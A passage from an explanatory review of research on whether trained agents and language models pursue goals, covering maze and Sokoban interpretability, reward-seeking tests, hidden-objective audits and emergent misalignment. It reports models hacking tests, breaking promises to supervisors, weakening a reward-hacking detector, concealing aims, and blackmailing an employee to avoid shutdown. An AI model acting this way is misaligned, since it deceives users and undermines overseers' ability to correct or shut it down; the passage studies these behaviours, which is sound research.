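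In another of their examples, a maze contains no cheese. No route is better than another for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants it behaves the same as one that doesn't care, and MacDermott's measure gives both a score of 0. A score of 0 for an unrewarded outcome may therefore mean only that the agent had no opportunity to bring it about.

### Reading activity and changing it

Looking inside a network might help answer questions about its goals that we can't settle from its behaviour alone. Researchers often begin with a probe, as Arghal and colleagues did. If a probe can locate the cheese in a maze from the network's activity, that activity contains information about the cheese, but the network may not use it.

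A probe can find information in a network that the agent doesn't use. Suppose an agent sees a picture of the whole maze but always goes right. If its first layers pass most of the picture on, a probe could locate the cheese from those layers very accurately, even though the cheese has no effect on what the agent does. If researchers edited the activity in those layers to indicate that the cheese was elsewhere, the agent would still go right.

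Changing the network's activity is therefore a better test than reading it with a probe, because it shows whether behaviour depends on what the probe found. But an edit can also change behaviour just by disrupting the network, so researchers need to compare it with an equally large edit that should make no difference.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have any recognisable form inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second program to identify a network's task from its weights. The second program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways, though they accept that the fault may lie with the second program. The experiments below avoid part of this difficulty because they examine one network's activity while it acts and do not require different networks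 to look alike.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco's maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in or near the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids, or channels, each roughly matching the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these by eye and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. They replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes divided changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in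 only 11%. Both replacements disturbed the network in other ways, so the difference is mostly due to the position of the cheese.

The effect was much smaller when averaged across all the squares of a maze. Replacing these channels changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. These averages may understate the effect, because most squares probably offer only one sensible move. The channels clearly carry some information besides the position of the cheese.

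The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer. The agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the agent's typical probability of making each correct move towards the chosen square. The average over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.647 per move, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1% of the time. The edit worked best for squares near the agent's usual route to the corner. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

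A fixed tendency such as "go right" can't explain these results, because the agent needed different moves to reach the chosen square in different mazes. Something in the network represents a place, and the agent chooses moves to get there. This is good evidence for the first of the two conditions for goal-directed action, that the agent's actions depend on where it represents the outcome to be.

The evidence that the agent values the cheese is weaker. The researchers recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. When they subtracted that change while the agent was moving, it became much less likely to head for the cheese. But adding the change a second time did not make the agent more likely to head for the cheese, and subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The edit seems to alter whether the agent detects cheese, not how much it values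 cheese. An agent with a simple habit of approaching any cheese it detects might respond the same way.

Training rewarded the agent for reaching the cheese, not the corner. Mini and colleagues found an edit that drew the agent further into the corner, but reversing it did not make the agent go there less. They found 11 channels that track the cheese but none that track the corner in the same way, so we know much less about why the agent goes to the corner.

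### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays it on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The network had no built-in model of the game and learned from reward alone. The question is whether it actually plans, since the networks that played the two-step task had looked like planners but were probably using memorised responses.

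The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone, so they were not simply computing the solution from the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate, as if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

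To test whether the agent followed these plans, they built 400 levels that each offered a short and a long route. In 200 of them the routes led the agent to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were routes for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally chose the short route. They edited its activity to represent that it would never use the squares on the short route and would take the first step of the long one. For comparison, they also made edits of similar size in random directions. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route.

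| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits often worked too, probably because many disturbances are enough to divert the agent from the short route. Their success varied greatly between random directions. The planned edits were much more effective in most cases, and the gap was smallest when the researchers edited the box's route in the first layer.

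Editing the agent's own route is less informative than editing the box's route. The activity being edited represents where the agent will step, so the edit might just change a stored list of moves. The box's route is something the agent's moves bring about in the world. The researchers stopped representing the first push once the agent had made it, but they continued to rule out the short route. The agent then had to find the remaining moves itself, including the walking needed to get behind the box for each push.

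Two studies of similar networks support this interpretation. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan in the network's activity that influenced its behaviour and predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. An observer might have mistaken the circling for aimless wandering, or the network for one of Orseau's devices.

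Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how such a plan forms in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some of the network's channels each represent one direction, and high activity at a square means that a box there will move that way. The connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. These connections extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which presumably blocks a route. This is better evidence of prediction than a good score on the two-step task, because it identifies what the network uses to predict.

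These networks have a memory laid out like the board, which probably made planning easier for them to learn and for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues leave open whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments.

The edits in Bush's experiment changed how the agent got the boxes to the targets, but it still took them there, as training had rewarded it for doing. To study the outcome itself, researchers could edit the activity to represent a target on an empty square and see whether the agent pushes a box onto that square. This would resemble the cheese edit, with the advantage that the agent would have to plan around obstacles to succeed.

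The same methods could help explain why the agent collects the useless keys. In a maze without chests, researchers could use a probe to check whether the agent's network represents that there are none, then edit its activity to represent a chest. If the agent collects more keys after the edit, its key collecting depends on chests, and it is pursuing at least some of the keys as a means. If it collects the same number, researchers can then test whether it is acting from habit or pursuing keys as an end.

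## Changing what a language model believes is rewarded or valued

Before researchers can edit an agent's network so that it represents a chest, they have to find the activity that represents chests. Language models are easier to test because they can learn from text that an outcome has become more valuable, or that a different action now produces it. If a model's behaviour changes before anyone has rewarded the new behaviour, the model has probably used the new fact.

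Two projects in 2026 took this approach. One changed what models believed about how their work was scored, and the other offered models outcomes they had said they preferred.

### When the grader and the user disagree

Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on a grader, a program that scores the model's answers, for example by running tests on its code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Earning a lot of reward doesn't make a model reward-seeking, because a policy can do that without representing reward, as Turner argued.

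A reward-seeking model and a model that tries to serve users behave identically when the grader rewards exactly what users want. To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to make what the grader rewards differ from what users want. One test used a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and gave an even number.

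Højmark and colleagues tried a systematic version of this, in which the prompt stated what the grader and a rival each preferred. It detected reward-seeking in both early and late versions of o3, which shifted towards the grader's preference. But the results depended on where in the prompt the preferences appeared. GPT-5.5 clearly followed the grader when the conflict was in the developer's instructions, but only weakly when it was in the user's message. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users, reasoning that graders would reward this.

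The researchers also distrust this method because they expected reward-seeking to increase over o3's training, and their other method showed an increase but this one didn't. That is a rather circular reason to prefer the other method, so it matters more whether the other method gives the right answer on models whose dispositions are already known.

### Two copies and opposite documents

The other method, contrastive synthetic-document fine-tuning, puts the new belief into the model's weights instead of its prompt:

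1. Choose two equally good ways to do something. In the programming language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. Choose a rival to the grader. Højmark and colleagues used the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European Union law that they expected to matter little.
3. Have a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and the rival prefers loops. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each side.
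4. Train one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents. Train another copy on documents in which the grader rewards loops and the rival prefers comprehensions.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without stating either preference, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what the grader and its rival favor, but never how a model responds. If they described models' responses, a copy could simply imitate them.

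The documents need to include a rival party because a model may otherwise infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early version of the experiment, the documents described only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Adding that the leadership prefers loops prevents this inference.

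The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate when the grader rewards loops

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that ignored the documents would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed the rival would have a negative gap.

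A difference in percentages can be misleading if a model nearly always uses comprehensions anyway, because there is little room for the rate to rise. Højmark and colleagues therefore often compare log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely a comprehension is than a loop. For the invented example, this gives

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.39 + 0.85 ≈ 2.2

Rates of 99% and 91% differ by 8 percentage points, but their gap in log-odds is about 2.3, slightly more than the log-odds gap between 80% and 30%.

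### Models with known dispositions

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version had a gap in favour of the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 points when users were the rival.

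The method was less successful with the user-pleasing version, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already leaned towards the grader, and that the training to please users had been the least effective of the three. This version had still moved towards users relative to the original. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests that a change in the gap is more reliable evidence than the sign of a single gap.

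Two models from another organisation, Redwood Research, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them on programming tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted. Both had learned to edit the tests, a form of reward hacking (getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend). On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked its tests. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi less.

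A narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why the gpt-oss model now followed the grader's supposed preferences about lists, because the documents never mentioned editing tests. Chance variation in the fine-tuning is also unlikely to explain it. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times with slightly different documents, the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%. However, any two of the five sets shared over 80% of their documents, so the results might vary more with completely new documents.

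### Growth over a training run

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints of o3, which are versions saved at different stages of its training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of programming style, six pairings of the four parties, and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader over each other party grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. This suggests that o3 had become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to any party the documents described. On tasks that included an ethical dilemma, however, the researchers estimated only a 0.17 probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown.

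The choice between comprehensions and loops is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. To get access to an editing tool, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The model could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often two checkpoints did so.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
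| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents in the top row did not make it noticeably more dishonest. Most strikingly, the bottom row shows that the late checkpoint became far more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but the leadership's wish for honesty had almost no effect. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in another test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

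Memory might explain part of the increase. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents in its written reasoning more often than the early one, and both almost always mentioned only the grader's preference. So the late checkpoint might have followed the grader because the grader's preference was the only one it recalled. To test this, Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap still grew, although very few of the early checkpoint's answers qualified.

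This doesn't fully settle the matter, because an answer in which the model recalled only the grader's preference would qualify. A stricter analysis would count only answers in which it recalled both preferences. Højmark and colleagues give one such example, in which the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, judged that the grader would mark an honest answer as a fail, and broke its promise. They chose the example to illustrate the point, so we can't tell how typical it is. When asked directly, all four checkpoints could state the documents' claims.

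The late checkpoint might also have found it easier to believe that a grader cares about quotation marks than that a company's leadership does. But when the researchers asked the models to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all parties, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

All the evidence of growth comes from one training run, but Højmark and colleagues cite related findings from Anthropic, a rival developer. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, editing the activity to counteract the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. These findings show that other models represent graders and that this can affect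 their behaviour, but they don't show whether the models would side with the grader in a conflict.

### How this differs from devaluation

The method resembles a devaluation test. The rat has no access to the lever when it learns that the pellets make it ill, and the model isn't writing programs when it learns what the grader rewards. By the time of the test, neither has been rewarded for behaving differently. Giving copies of the model opposite documents also serves much the same purpose as making some rats ill from the food they worked for and others ill from a different food.

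The documents change which action earns the grader's approval without making that approval less valuable. This is more like switching the supplies behind the two hatches than poisoning the pellets. To change its behavior in response, the model has to combine a new fact about what the grader rewards with an existing tendency to do what the grader rewards.

This has some bearing on whether a trained system can seek an outcome that was never rewarded. OpenAI presumably never rewarded o3 specifically for preferring single quotation marks to double ones. If o3 uses single quotation marks because it believes the grader wants them, it is bringing about an unrewarded outcome as a means to approval. Approval itself doesn't count as an unrewarded outcome, because it accompanied reward throughout training.

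The measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid retraining, so that it can keep pursuing something else. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both models act on their beliefs about the grader.

New documents might distinguish a model that pursues approval as an end from one that pursues it only to avoid retraining. Suppose the documents said that a certain grader's scores are deleted unread and affect nothing. The second model would then have no reason to follow this grader's preferences, but the first would still follow them. A model with a habit of doing whatever it associates with graders would also follow them, so the experimenter would have to rule out that explanation in some other way.

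Fine-tuning, like retraining a network on pellets, might change the model's style directly instead of giving it a reason to change. Each copy reads as much about comprehensions as about loops, so repetition can't explain a gap between the copies. Fine-tuning could still have a subtler side effect, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after it. However, they used the same documents and settings for the test-editing models as for the original ones, so a side effect of the documents alone wouldn't explain the jump from 33 points to 86.

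### Offering models what they say they prefer

Reward-seeking concerns an outcome closely tied to training. Researchers can also ask models which outcomes they prefer when the options are unrelated to their scores, such as which animals to save. Models answer consistently enough for researchers to give each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more reliably a model chooses that outcome over others.

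Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they prefer. They first estimated the preferences of seven models as utilities, which correctly predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices. Most of the preferences were unsurprising. The models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer and ranked humans far above cockroaches. Other preferences were more troubling, such as a tendency to value people in some countries above people in others.

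The researchers then entered the models in imaginary writing competitions. The models wrote essays, grant proposal summaries or technical incident reports, or translated a passage from Chinese. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece of writing was better, without knowing the promised outcomes.

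If preferred outcomes motivated the models, the writing they produced for those outcomes should win more than half the time. The researchers made similar comparisons for three other changes to the prompt. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to try its hardest against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
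| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. The judges declared a tie in more than half of these 8,400 pairs, so the 51.2% covers only the pairs where they saw a difference. Urging the models to try harder reliably improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could detect better writing on these tasks when models produced it.

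Urging produced essays that easily beat those from the ordinary prompt, so the models had room to do better. But preferred outcomes didn't improve the writing, and those essays won 48.6% of the time against the ordinary prompt. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either.

There is no sign that a stronger preference led to better work. If the preferences had just been too weak, preferred outcomes should have won more often when the difference in utility was larger. Zhou and Ackerman found a slope of 0.0040 for this relationship, with a 95% interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. When they compared preferred outcomes with a competition that offered no outcome, the slope was 0.0047, with an interval from −0.0060 to 0.0154. Both intervals include zero.

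They don't rule out a modest effect. In another analysis, the win rate rose by 0.7 percentage points for each unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2. The differences in utility ranged from 0.31 to 4.23. At the top of the interval, preferred outcomes would win about 13 points more often in the most unequal pairs than in the most equal ones:

3.2 × (4.23 − 0.31) ≈ 13

In the 10% of pairs with the largest differences, preferred outcomes won 57.3% of the time. According to a forum post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, this result came entirely from the political policies, and the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low. They did not write better for policies they ranked high than they did when no outcome was offered.

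The main comparison may be limited because only one of its four categories, policies, included outcomes the models clearly opposed, such as a national ban on abortion. In the other three, even the low-ranked outcomes were mildly good, such as saving one jellyfish. So most of the comparisons tested whether a model would work harder for a large good than for a small one, not whether it would hold back to prevent something bad.

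Models may have written worse in the harmful-outcome condition, where winning might fund a bioweapon, for instance, because they were trying to lose and so prevent the harm. But reading about bioweapons may also make a model cautious and spoil its writing. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell the model that the sponsor will fund the weapon whoever wins. Losing would then no longer prevent the harm, so if the model still wrote badly, reading about the weapon was probably the cause.

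### Objections and replies

One reader of the forum post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing, and that models with reasoning turned on rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to believe the scenario. This reply is reasonable, but a mention of bioweapons might affect a model even in a story it knows is fiction. A model can also act on a belief it never writes down, as Højmark and colleagues note about graders.

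Another reader asked how people would behave in the same competition. The researchers agreed that a human comparison would be useful, but said they couldn't afford one and that their conclusion stood without it. Its absence does weaken their claim that the preferences don't motivate models in the way that similar preferences might motivate people or animals. The study shows that the offers didn't improve the models' writing, but people might not write a better essay about bicycle lanes for 60 pandas than for one jellyfish either.

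A third reader pointed to contrary evidence in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale up to 100. In separate sessions, they asked the models to choose one of two tasks to carry out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Higher ratings also correlated with better work (0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked for the rating).

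The researchers replied that they had kept the task the same and changed only its outcome, whereas Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks. Their tasks ranged from explaining a program to counting to a billion. A model that says it is motivated to do a task may in effect be predicting that it will do the task well, so it could easily have reported low motivation for a task it couldn't do and then done it badly. The correlation between reported motivation and performance is therefore weak evidence that motivation improved the work.

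Nahum and colleagues also added sentences to the prompt meant to change a model's motivation. Telling models there was no point in trying hard led to shorter and worse answers, but this is close to instructing them to try less hard. Promising a $1,000 reward is a better comparison with saving pandas, because it offers an outcome. The promise made models more likely to choose a task, but the motivating prompts had mixed effects on the quality of their work.

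### When the odds change but the rule does not

A model can also fail to pursue an outcome because it is wrong about how to get it. *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models played rock-paper-scissors and chose between two opponents, Sam and Alex, in each round. For the first 40 rounds, one opponent was easier to beat. If that was Sam, for example, a model that chose Sam might win 70% of the time, draw 15% and lose 15%, and Alex would be the better choice for the next 40 rounds.

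In some games, the prompt contained a rule that was accurate at first, such as "Sam is not very good at this game". Models given the rule were slow to adjust when the odds changed. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast adjusted least, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat better. The effect of extra reasoning varied by model.

The evidence that something had changed would have built up quickly. While Sam is the easy opponent, the chance of losing to Sam three times in a row is

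0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.003

Psychologists have found in many experiments that people also tend to stick to a rule after it stops working. Long practice can't explain why these models did so, though it looks like habit, because Sam and Alex were new to them. The models may have given more weight to the prompt than to their own results, or treated the rule as an instruction to choose Sam. In either case, a model might have had winning as its goal throughout, since the experiment changed how to win but not the value of winning.

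If an experimenter tells a model that a key opens a chest, and the model later finds that it doesn't, the model may keep collecting keys because it still believes what it was told. The experimenter should ask the model what it now expects a key to do before concluding that it values keys for their own sake.

### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, investigated whether models act on their preferences without being told to. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

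In the other studies, too, the effects appeared more in what models chose than in how well they worked. The promise of $1,000 influenced models' choice of task more consistently than motivating prompts improved their work. Højmark's models chose between two equally easy writing styles, or between keeping and breaking a promise. Zhou and Ackerman measured only the quality of the work and found no effect of preference. So a model's stated preferences may help us predict what it will choose or recommend, but be of little use in predicting how hard it will work.

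Training may explain this, because developers generally want a model to do a task well whatever is at stake, so training would do little to teach it to save its best work for outcomes it prefers. On some difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the strongest encouragement Zhou and Ackerman could think of made no difference, apparently because the models were already performing as well as they could.

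If this is right, the writing competitions were a poor test of motivation, and a choice between two actions would be a better one. Choosing pandas over jellyfish in a questionnaire isn't enough, because the model may just be giving the answer that sounds best. Suppose instead that a model has to order office paper from one of two equally good suppliers. While comparing them, it reads that one gives part of its profits to protect elephants and the other gives the same amount to protect cockroaches, but it isn't asked which animal it prefers.

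If the model usually orders from the supplier that protects elephants, the researchers can swap the two suppliers' causes and see whether it switches suppliers. They can then tell it that both suppliers have stopped donating. If it had been buying paper partly to protect elephants, it should no longer prefer one supplier over the other. Before telling it this, the researchers could also raise the price of the supplier that protects elephants to find out how much of the office's money the model would spend on protecting them.

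## Testing language models for aims left out of their training

Højmark and colleagues tested whether o3 would change its quotation marks to please a grader, but they could only presume that OpenAI had never rewarded that choice. Researchers who run the training themselves can be more certain, because they can pick a set of behaviours that all lead to the same outcome, reinforce only some of them, and see whether the model also does the others.

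If the model does, it may be pursuing the common outcome, or it may have learned a style of response that happens to cover the whole set. To help tell these apart, researchers can block the usual means to that outcome and see whether the model finds another, much as a new switch would help show whether an agent is pursuing keys.

### Chocolate in the recipes

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer and uses that prediction as the reward. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One was giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate, even in dishes where it doesn't belong. They trained a language model on documents that presented these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them but not the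 other five.

The model also exploited biases from the withheld group. This comes close to directly answering whether a trained system can seek an outcome that training never rewarded, because the researchers knew exactly which behaviours they had reinforced. If chocolate was one of the five withheld biases, for example, nothing in the second stage made it more likely, so the model had to combine a fact from the documents with a tendency to do what reward models score highly. The agents in Lampinen's mazes mostly failed to use stored information in ways they hadn't practised, but this model had practised on 47 similar cases.

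If this reading is right, the model added chocolate to get a high rating. High ratings had accompanied reward all along, as the grader's approval had in Højmark's experiments.

Less interesting explanations are also possible. Reading about chocolate in recipes might make a model write about it more often, so the model should be compared with a copy that has read the same documents but never learned to exploit any bias. The model may also have learned to do whatever those documents mention, without pursuing high ratings. To test this, researchers could add documents reporting that the reward models have changed and now rate recipes lower for including chocolate. If the model were pursuing high ratings, it would then leave chocolate out.

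Researchers could then block the model's usual way of raising its rating. Suppose the user is allergic to chocolate, so the model shouldn't add it, but the model has a tool for choosing which of two reward models will score its answer, and one is known to be generous. Choosing a reward model is very different from adding an ingredient, so if the model picks the generous one without a hint, and shows no such preference when the answer won't be scored, it is probably pursuing the rating.

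The researchers had also trained the model to conceal its aims, so asking it about them would have been less useful. They gave the model to four teams who didn't know how it had been trained, and three worked out what it was doing. The fourth could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data.

### Reading about reward hacking

Training on documents alone can change how a model behaves. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, used two sets of invented documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set said that Claude tries to maximise its reward and always hacks when it can, while the other said that it follows the user's intent and never hacks. Both sets discussed reward hacking about equally often, and neither contained an example of it.

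The researchers trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them requests that invited cheating. One request was for a positive review of a phone, and a response counted as a hack if, for example, it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. The researchers also counted how often a model's written reasoning was about maximising reward. The table gives percentages of responses for two of the models, a version of Claude Haiku and an internal model labelled XL.

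| Model and measure | No documents | "Never hacks" documents | "Always hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Two other models did not fit the pattern. The "always hacks" documents did not increase hacking in one, and the "never hacks" documents did not reduce it in the other, which often gave incoherent answers.

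Hu and colleagues then trained the Haiku models further. The effects of the documents remained when this training rewarded only the format of answers. The model trained on documents about a hacking Claude tried to overwrite the program that tested its code in 0.09% of Python tasks, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set of documents. More realistic training, on examples of good answers or with rewards for being helpful, honest and harmless, reduced these attempts to about zero and removed nearly all of the increase in deception. Smaller effects sometimes survived. For example, models trained on documents about an honest Claude still hacked less after the realistic training that used rewards.

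These results are weaker evidence of an aim than the withheld biases are. The documents described what Claude does, so the models may have been acting like the Claude they had read about. Højmark's documents did not have this problem because they never described how a model responds.

A model that hacks may be seeking reward, or it may be playing a character known for hacking. Researchers could test which by writing documents in which Claude cares only about reward but graders catch every hack and score it at zero. A model seeking reward should then stop hacking and look for another way to score well, while one playing the character might continue.

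A follow-up experiment bears more directly on where aims come from. Hu and colleagues took models that had learned from examples to be helpful, and by then rarely reasoned about reward, and trained them further with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All the models began to hack more, but those that had earlier read about a reward-maximising Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the others. Reward had reinforced the same kind of behaviour in all of them, but their earlier reading influenced the reasons they gave for it.

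### From insecure code to enslaving humanity

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of its training examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The model learned by imitating the examples, without any reward. Asked about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes praised tyrants or recommended that AI enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

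Training on insecure code alone did not have this effect. In a control experiment, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its answers to the other questions stayed normal.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for succeeding at tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage the researchers' work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented these other behaviors, though it still learned to cheat.

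Betley's model mostly gave alarming answers to questions, which it could do just by adopting a style or a role. Sabotage is better evidence of an aim because it changes something outside the conversation. When researchers asked MacDiarmid's model to help write a program that detects reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the program in 12% of attempts, although no one had rewarded it for making hacking harder to detect.

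The model may have weakened the detector to avoid being caught, or it may have come to sabotage any work it is given. Asking it to write a spam filter would help distinguish these explanations, since a model trying to avoid being caught has no reason to weaken a spam filter. The researchers could also lock the detector's code and let the model choose the examples used to test it. If the model chose examples that hid the detector's weaknesses, it would have found another way to reach the same outcome.

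### Advising other people

The effects of training can also spread in beneficial ways. In a test that Anthropic often uses, a model working as a company's email assistant discovers that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the employee. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from doing this. They measured its average rate of misconduct across this test and two others, which involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

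Training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant behaves well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% with new examples in which the assistant also reasons about its values, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this material.

Ordinary conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced the same improvement. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations matched 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that revision the rate was 19%.

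The model learned to act well in situations where training had only shown it giving advice. It's less clear that it was pursuing an aim, since a general reluctance to do shameful things would be enough to make it decline to blackmail someone.

Oddly, the blackmailing model looks more goal-directed than the model given the advice training. Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. In one example, it reasoned that a shutdown would end its ability to do so and that blackmail was the most effective way to prevent the shutdown. After the advice training, a model in the same situation listed five options, including legitimate persuasion, and concluded that it should comply because the company's leaders had the right to decide. That response might express a wish to see legitimate decisions carried out, or the model might just be writing as a thoughtful adviser would.

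To test whether a model wants a decision to shut it down carried out, researchers could stage an accidental failure. For example, the model might notice that the shutdown order went to a dead email address, though no one had asked it to check. A model that wants the decision carried out should tell someone, and try another manager if its first message bounces, whereas one that only avoids misconduct could move on to its next email.

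### What pretraining contributes

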